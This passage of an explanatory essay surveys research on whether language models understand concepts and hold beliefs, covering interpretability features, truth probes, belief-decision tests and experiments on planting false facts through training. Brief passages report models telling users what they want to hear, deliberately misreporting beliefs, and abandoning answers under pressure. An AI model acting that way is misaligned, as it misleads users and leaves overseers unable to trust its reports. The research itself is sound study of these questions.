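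Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave the small model GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings of how they experience things. They then measured how well the model and people agreed about which words were similar in this respect. On an English test set, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, so the model hadn't just learnt facts about particular English words. But when the extra training used questions and answers instead of ratings, the model barely improved at giving ratings. Although training on ratings can't give a model senses, it had apparently taught this one how people rate words, and that knowledge was tied to the format of the training.

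Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, from colour and taste to emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated maximum of about 0.87. Larger models did better. The gap between models and people on direct questions has therefore narrowed but not closed. The senses were still the weakest area in the two small Gemma models that the researchers examined most closely.

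The same models did much worse when nobody told them what to look for. The researchers gave them 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that each noun brought to mind. People tend to mention feelings and experiences, while the models mentioned more words that are merely associated with the noun. The models also differed from people over which nouns called up feelings, social situations or things one can perceive. The best correlation between a model and people was 0.38, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

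This second gap is bigger but is weaker evidence about understanding. A judge asked about "justice" might list courts, laws and appeals where someone else would mention anger at an unfair referee, but the judge doesn't understand the word any less. Training a model to converse also seems to cause part of the gap, since Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without that training were moderately more like people. What a model mentions first depends partly on the style its developers gave it. A model's ratings show that it knows more about the feelings connected with a word than its lists suggest.

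### Concepts, facts and principles inside a model

Probes can find more than grammar. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings about models' internal workings to argue that understanding in a model can take three forms, each building on the one before.

Conceptual understanding requires an internal pattern that connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found such a pattern, which they call a feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The feature became active when text in different languages named the bridge or described it as the coloured bridge in San Francisco, and also for photographs of it. Its strongest activations were all for that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its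 physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of stating that it had none.

Like deleting grammatical number in BERT, the intervention shows that the feature influences what the model writes, and isn't just something an observer can detect. Another feature, for eyes, responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)", and to lines of computer code that draw eyes, which suggests how widely such a pattern can apply. But some features that Chlapanis and colleagues found for emotion and the senses in the Gemma models also responded to words outside the category.

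A model with a bridge feature might still know nothing about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz therefore add factual understanding, in which the model connects its features to represent how things are, for instance by linking Michael Jordan with basketball. A model reaches principled understanding when it replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that produces them all. Researchers have observed this in small networks. Such a network only memorises its training examples for a long time, then suddenly starts to solve new ones, and its internal workings usually become simpler at the same time. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, the network begins as LOOK-UP and turns into something like EQUATION.

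The evidence is strongest for particular features and for small networks doing narrow tasks. Beckmann and Queloz rightly don't assume that a large model has reached the highest level on every subject. They stress that a single model runs many mechanisms in parallel. It may work out one answer from a principle, reproduce another from its training text and produce a third by a crude rule of thumb. People also mix methods to some extent, and most adults know 7 × 8 by heart but calculate 17 × 8. However, a person usually notices when a remembered answer conflicts with a calculated one, while a model may not detect the conflict.

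Parallel mechanisms would explain why GPT-4o could define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then break it. It could have recalled the definition from the many textbooks that contain one, but it had to find the rhyming word in some other way. If that is right, asking which mechanism produced a given answer is more useful than asking whether the model as a whole understands rhyme.

### Fair tests

A model may do well on a test because its training text included the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. To avoid this, Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training text had been collected. Berko used the made-up word "wug" for the same reason, since children could not have heard its plural before.

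Tests can also make models look worse than they are. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six sets of physics problems used to compare models. All six contained faults, such as wrong official answers, ambiguous questions and mistakes in marking. When a model's answer differs from the official one, someone therefore has to check which is wrong. Once the experts had corrected for the faults, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems in every set when given four attempts at each, though its average over single attempts better measures its reliability. The published scores had substantially understated what the strongest models could do.

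The demands of a task affect how well models do, as they do for children. A child who fails Give-N may still point to the right picture. Measuring a model's probabilities for "is" and "are" is similarly undemanding, because the model doesn't have to understand a question about grammar or explain its answer. Rhyming is more demanding, because a model trained on text has never heard the words. But that probably doesn't fully explain why GPT-4o failed to find a rhyme, since it could tell afterwards that the words didn't rhyme.

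A test can be unfair because of its passing standard as well as its task. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a standard where a model that had defined a concept correctly and made some correct judgements counted as understanding the concept only if it got ten more judgements right. Requiring more correct judgements beforehand raised the success rate only modestly. But ten out of ten is a strict requirement, since someone with a 93% chance of judging each example correctly, independently of the others, will get all ten right only about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48).

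### Errors that no human would make

Mancoridis and colleagues are right that exams designed for people may not work for models. If a model can go wrong in ways that people don't, a correct definition is weaker evidence of what else it can do. Strange errors therefore give us less reason to infer understanding from a good answer. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that when teachers judge that a student has understood a principle, they are predicting that she will solve many different problems, and they ask her for an explanation because it is quicker than watching her solve them all. A model's explanation may not support the same prediction.

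A strange error doesn't necessarily show a complete lack of understanding. How much an error counts against understanding should depend on how much of the word's use it affects, not on who else makes it. A model that recognises haiku in a dozen languages clearly knows a good deal about them, even if it occasionally miscounts a syllable in a way few poets would. When a three-year-old hands over six fish after being asked for four, her mistake is very human, but it is strong evidence that she doesn't know what "four" means.

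A speaker's partial understanding is harder to work with when the speaker is of an unfamiliar kind. When a four-year-old says that she waited an hour, her father knows roughly what she has got right and what she hasn't, because he has met other four-year-olds. Nobody has such experience with a new model, and experience with the previous one may be out of date. Asking a chatbot to judge a dozen new pairs of words, some of which only look as if they rhyme, is a better test of whether it understands "slant rhyme" than asking for a definition.

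## Tests of belief in language models

A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia will probably write that the capital is Canberra. It can also say which country's parliament meets in Canberra and correct a user who thinks the capital is Sydney. It uses the sentence competently, but competent speakers don't believe everything they say. Kripke's disquotation principle is of some help with a child, because her father can usually tell whether she has thought about the question and is being sincere. It is much less clear what would count as sincerity in a language model. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of belief that don't require trusting what the model says, such as whether its answers fit its decisions.

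### From answering to believing

The most direct argument that language models have beliefs starts from ordinary conversation. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) begin with observations, for example that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. As Millière and Buckner explain, Cappelen and Dever hold that people reliably recognise answers in everyday life and should trust the same practice when they talk to a model. Cappelen and Dever then argue that answering a question requires some beliefs and intentions, so anyone with good reason to say that ChatGPT answered has equally good reason to say that it has them.

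Like Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever consider it a fallacy to reply that the model is just predicting words. They also deny that a model's mistakes show it has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and wander off in the middle of a conversation, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

These replies show that word prediction and mistakes don't rule out belief, but the argument for belief depends on the model answering questions. A pocket calculator shows 56 when someone enters 7 × 8, and people call this the answer without thinking the calculator believes anything. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say ChatGPT understands a question mean it literally and aren't pretending. That may be right, but people can mean it literally and still be mistaken, like the onlooker who took Jones for a chess genius. With a child, people also have evidence from what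 she does when she isn't talking.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan recommended more caution in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2024). He argued that when people ask a model who first walked on the Moon, they are really asking which words would be likely to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is the right answer to both questions. He didn't object to people casually saying that a model believes something, but he thought that belief in the full sense requires an ability to check claims against the world, which a model that only continues text doesn't have. This part of his argument applies to fewer systems now, because many can search the web or run a program and then correct what they wrote.

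### Representing the world and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that there is strong evidence that language models have internal states that represent the world, but they leave open whether models are disposed to act as believers do.

One of Millière and Buckner's main examples of representation is a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. Using probes, the researchers could identify each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all games with one of these openings out of the training data, the model still played those games equally well. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers could also change the model's record of a square, and its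 next move was then legal on the altered board. They add that later work found many local, sometimes conflicting rules inside the model, so its representation of the board may be less unified than the probe results suggest.

On most theories, a state that represents a board counts as a belief only if it also combines with desires to guide action. The best evidence that a model's states do this comes from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. They break a large job into steps, test their code and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the fault is in a particular file. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate to say this because users set the agent's goals and each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones. The first reason seems weak, since an employee who fixes what her manager tells her to fix still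 has beliefs about the fault.

They consider instability a more serious problem. If slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, it is hard to attribute that behaviour to settled beliefs. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and write different things because users want to hear different things. If the second answer is right, the model has stable beliefs, but we can't infer them from what it writes.

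Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025) are more confident that agents with a memory have beliefs. They describe a simulated town in which a language model runs each inhabitant, using a file of written observations, goals and plans. One inhabitant, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited all the others and asked what they would like to do there. On this account, an agent believes a claim if its memory file contains a sentence expressing it, because that sentence affects the agent's plans much as a belief would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that interpretationism and most forms of dispositionalism imply that such agents have beliefs. Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism is an exception because it also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise, so an agent without consciousness could be only a borderline case.

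Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, by some of these theories, much simpler systems that don't use language also have beliefs. It is therefore less informative to know that a system meets such a theory's conditions than to know how well belief explains its behavior.

### Predicting decisions from a degree of belief

To learn how sure his daughter is that the ball is under the sofa, a father can ask her, bet her a biscuit, or watch where she looks first. If her words and actions come from the same degree of confidence, some of them should help him predict the others. Smolin and Wilder (2026) applied this idea to nine language models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

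The researchers used 500 cases from each of three areas. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result.

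Each model responded to 16 prompts about every case, in separate conversations. One prompt called for a numerical probability, and two called for a choice from five ranges or descriptions, such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 called for a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 were four sets of three matching questions. The table shows one set for the kidney patients.

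| Kind of question | What the model had to decide |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether to screen, if patients with at least a 33.3% chance of disease should be screened |
| Bet | Whether to accept a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not |
| Cost of errors | Whether to screen, if missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one |

These questions match because someone who believes to degree *p* that the patient is ill can expect to gain 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points from the bet, which is more than zero only if *p* is above 1/3. In general, a bet that gains *r* points or loses one is worth taking if *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). The other sets used gains of 4, 9 and 19 points, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

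Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number between 0 and 1, *z*, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, *a* = 1 means that the model screens the patient or takes the bet, and the probability of this depends on *z* as follows:

logit Pr(*a* = 1) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability *x* is the natural logarithm of its odds, *x*/(1 − *x*). The constants *α* and *β* are specific to each kind of decision, and *β* must be positive, so a higher degree of belief makes the action more likely. When *β* is large, the choice switches sharply around a particular value of *z*. For example, if *α* is 2.08 and *β* is 3, the model takes the bet half the time when *z* is 1/3, about eight times in nine when *z* is 1/2, and about once in nine when *z* is 1/5. To keep *z* on the scale of ordinary probabilities, the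 researchers assumed that the number a model gives when asked for a probability equals *z* on average.

They estimated the constants from most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success mainly by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order; guessing would give 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. Smaller and older models did much worse. Their decisions tended to change with *z*, but weakly and with a lot of noise.

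For capable models, constants estimated from two kinds of question also predicted responses to the third kind well, and constants estimated from two subject areas predicted responses in the third equally well. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference. The most capable models also came close to the thresholds they had been told to use, whereas weaker ones often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder think even these models may have something like degrees of belief, but not ones that work as exact probabilities.

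Smolin and Wilder test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict what it will do. They don't claim to settle what belief is, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the model believes anything. Interpretationists have much less room to disagree, since this kind of predictive success is their criterion for belief. But a simple program that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would pass the test perfectly. The prompts also asked the models to write out their reasoning first, so a model might have worked out a probability and applied the rule in that text. The results therefore show that capable models' decisions are organised as a believer's would be in one-off choices about yes-or-no questions, but not whether the models have anything else that people associate with belief.

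### When stated confidence and decisions disagree

Models were less consistent in earlier experiments. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely future events were and then had them bet on the same events. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 40%, the model should bet that the event will happen. No model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they could follow the rules of betting.

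The models' bets did agree with one another when the researchers changed the scoring method. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the betting prompt revealed the market's estimate and described the market as fair. A bettor who trusts the market more than her own first guess has little reason to back the side she first favoured. That would make the mismatch weaker evidence against the models having beliefs, although it wouldn't explain why they bet as they did.

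Another of Pal and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain in this way. The models estimated a patient's chance of having diabetes from some measurements, then estimated it again after seeing the rest. The researchers compared the second estimate with the one that Bayes' theorem implied from the models' other answers. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model and about 50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though it used more information. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the problem before answering. They were also older than the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested. Both differences may have contributed to the worse results.

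A model's decisions can also contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the diagnoses reflect a difference between patients that the stated probabilities don't. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four medical tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

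Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions carried some information beyond their stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and task, though not always much. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended reasoning, and by about 15% for Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout. In most combinations, the model also tended to make choices better suited to an ill patient when it stated a higher probability of illness. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' stated probabilities are imperfect but useful summaries of what guides their decisions. They add that a model could pass such tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs, so passing means only that the tests haven't ruled out the reported belief.

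People often fail to act on their stated confidence too. A woman may say that her train will almost certainly be on time and still leave an hour early. This is why Smolin and Wilder treat each response as a noisy sign of belief instead of looking for a single contradiction. With the best models, however, the noise was small. One numerical answer gave over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers together.

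### Giving way under pressure

A believer should also defend a confident answer more readily than a guess. Pal and colleagues tested this by telling models that their answers were wrong. They scored each model from −1 to 1, where 1 means that it always gave up less confident answers more readily and −1 means the opposite. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. One small model scored −0.89 on a set of factual questions, so it was more likely to abandon answers it had been more confident in.

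In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) test whether language models have "core beliefs", truths on which people build their view of the world and which they can hardly give up without seeing reality differently. They challenged models in conversations about science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Most models failed to keep a stable view. Some recent ones were more stable, but they also eventually gave up key commitments. Sokol and colleagues conclude that current models lack an important part of human cognition, even though they have become better at arguing.

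This is good evidence that pressure can change what models write, but it is less clear that it changes what they believe. A boy whose older sister insists for an hour that the Moon is made of cheese may agree just so that she'll leave him alone. If a model concedes that the Earth is flat, a researcher could test the concession by asking how long a flight from Sydney to Santiago takes. An answer that assumes a round Earth would suggest that the model had conceded only in words, while one that fits a flat Earth would suggest that it had either changed its view or started to play along.

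A model's answers can also change when nobody is arguing with it. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after processing 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. People also sometimes change their minds after reading a book of about that length, but they would usually remember the book and could say whether it had persuaded them.

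Without such influences, the best models now seem fairly stable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes tests in which researchers asked models the same question several times, using questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The most capable models rarely contradicted themselves, but models given extra training on a narrow task often did, on subjects including AI safety and their own inner workings. The instability that worried Goldstein and Levinstein may therefore be partly specific to certain models and kinds of training.

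### Facts added by training

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief on purpose. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues tested several ways of adding false facts to language models and asked how deeply the models believed them. They checked whether a model used the false fact in related tasks and whether it kept to the fact when someone challenged it. They also used probes to check whether the model's internal activity for the false fact resembled its activity for things it had learnt in the usual way.

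Suppose the false fact is that bakers always bake cakes at 300 °C. A model that has only learnt to repeat the sentence will give that temperature when asked for it. If the model also estimates a higher electricity bill for a bakery, without any mention of the temperature, the false fact functions in some ways like a belief.

Telling the model the fact in a prompt, or editing a small part of the network, didn't produce deep belief by these measures. Training on many artificial documents that took the fact for granted often did. But facts that contradicted basic world knowledge remained fragile, and the model's internal activity for them differed from its activity for things it had learnt normally. This recalls the children who had heard that the Earth is round but seemed to picture flat ground, since in both cases it seems to have been easier to learn to repeat a claim than to fit it in with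 everything else taken to be true.

These results weaken the claim that models merely repeat their training text. Repetition would explain why a model states an implanted fact, but not why it uses the fact in a calculation several steps away. The results also show that two models can produce the same sentence with very different internal support for it, so the sentence alone is a poor guide to how either model will behave.

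### Looking for belief inside a model

If a model has beliefs, researchers might hope to find them in its internal activity without relying on what it writes. Millière and Buckner describe four standards that Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 for deciding whether an internal state is like a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the state should tend to track the truth, at least on subjects the model knows about.
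- **Coherence:** it should respect logic, so that the model doesn't treat a sentence and its negation as both true.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

Early probes for truth did badly on the second and third standards. Researchers trained them on the model's internal activity for sentences labelled true or false. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negations of the same sentences, the probes did worse than chance. They seem to have learnt something that usually accompanies truth. For instance, a probe might respond to how often "Paris" and "capital of France" occur together. It would then correctly label "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but would also label "Paris is not the capital of France" as true and "Rome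 is not the capital of France" as false.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered a more exact explanation later in 2024. They found that truth affected the internal activity of several models in two ways. In simplified form, the list of numbers **v** that represents a sentence is roughly

**v** = **m** + *t***g** + *ts***h**

Here *t* is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, *s* is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negated one, and **m** is an average. The list **g** gives the effect of truth that is the same for all sentences, while **h** gives an effect that reverses in negated ones. In positive sentences, *s* is always 1, so a probe trained only on them can't separate the two effects and may learn to read **g** + **h**. In a negated sentence, the part that depends on truth is *t*(**g** − **h**). If **g** and **h** are at right angles, the probe's reading of it is

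*t*(**g** − **h**) · (**g** + **h**) = *t*(|**g**|² − |**h**|²)

If **h** is longer than **g**, the result has the wrong sign, so the probe will tend to call true sentences false and false ones true. Training a probe on both positive and negated sentences lets it find **g** alone, which made Bürger and colleagues' probes much more accurate on negated sentences.

This is progress on coherence, but it leaves two problems. Researchers still have to check that the model uses what the probe finds, as with grammatical number. The labels also record what the researchers take to be true, and Yamin and colleagues note that such probes bring in outside information. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect probe for the model's beliefs would mark that claim as true, and the researchers would count this as the probe's mistake.

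According to Millière and Buckner, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that the probability a model gives to a word is not the same as its confidence in a claim. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of only 40% as the first word because it may start with "The capital is Canberra" instead, not because it is unsure of the capital.

### Whose belief it would be

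When a child says that the ball is under the sofa, it is clear that the child is the one who has the belief. With a chatbot, there are several candidates. Millions of people may be using the same trained model at once, each in a separate conversation, and in some of those conversations the model is playing a character. In a 2025 paper, David Chalmers discussed what people are talking to when they talk to a chatbot, and Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin took up the question again in 2026. According to Smolin and Wilder, the main candidates are the trained model, the model together with the text of one conversation, and the model while it has a particular persona.

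A chatbot asked to play a medieval doctor may explain that a fever comes from too much blood. The trained model is unlikely to believe this, since it would give the next user a modern explanation. The boy who pretended that the carpet was a lake gave up the game for ice cream, but it is harder to say what would bring a chatbot out of character. Its usual helpful manner also comes from training, so one could see the ordinary assistant as another character rather than as what remains when the chatbot stops acting.

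Another difficulty with treating the trained model as the believer is that its weights usually stay fixed after release, whatever users tell it. Within a conversation, though, the model can take new information into account. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's view that someone who can't change a belief in response to strong evidence against it doesn't have the belief. If Helton is right, the conversation is a better candidate for the believer than the trained model, although most of what it relies on is stored in weights shared across conversations.

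Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the conversation before them. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which passage came before. Answers given after one passage still helped to predict those given after another, but answers that followed the same passage usually predicted each other better. The trained model seems to supply a starting point, and each conversation can move the answers away from it.

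A language model may also keep track of less during a conversation than a person would. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) used a game in which the model secretly chooses something and the user tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A child who has chosen an elephant can remember it until the end of the game, but the models' choices shifted between turns unless the choice was written into the conversation. So a chatbot that says it has thought of an animal may give answers that are all consistent with an elephant, even though it hadn't settled on one at the start.
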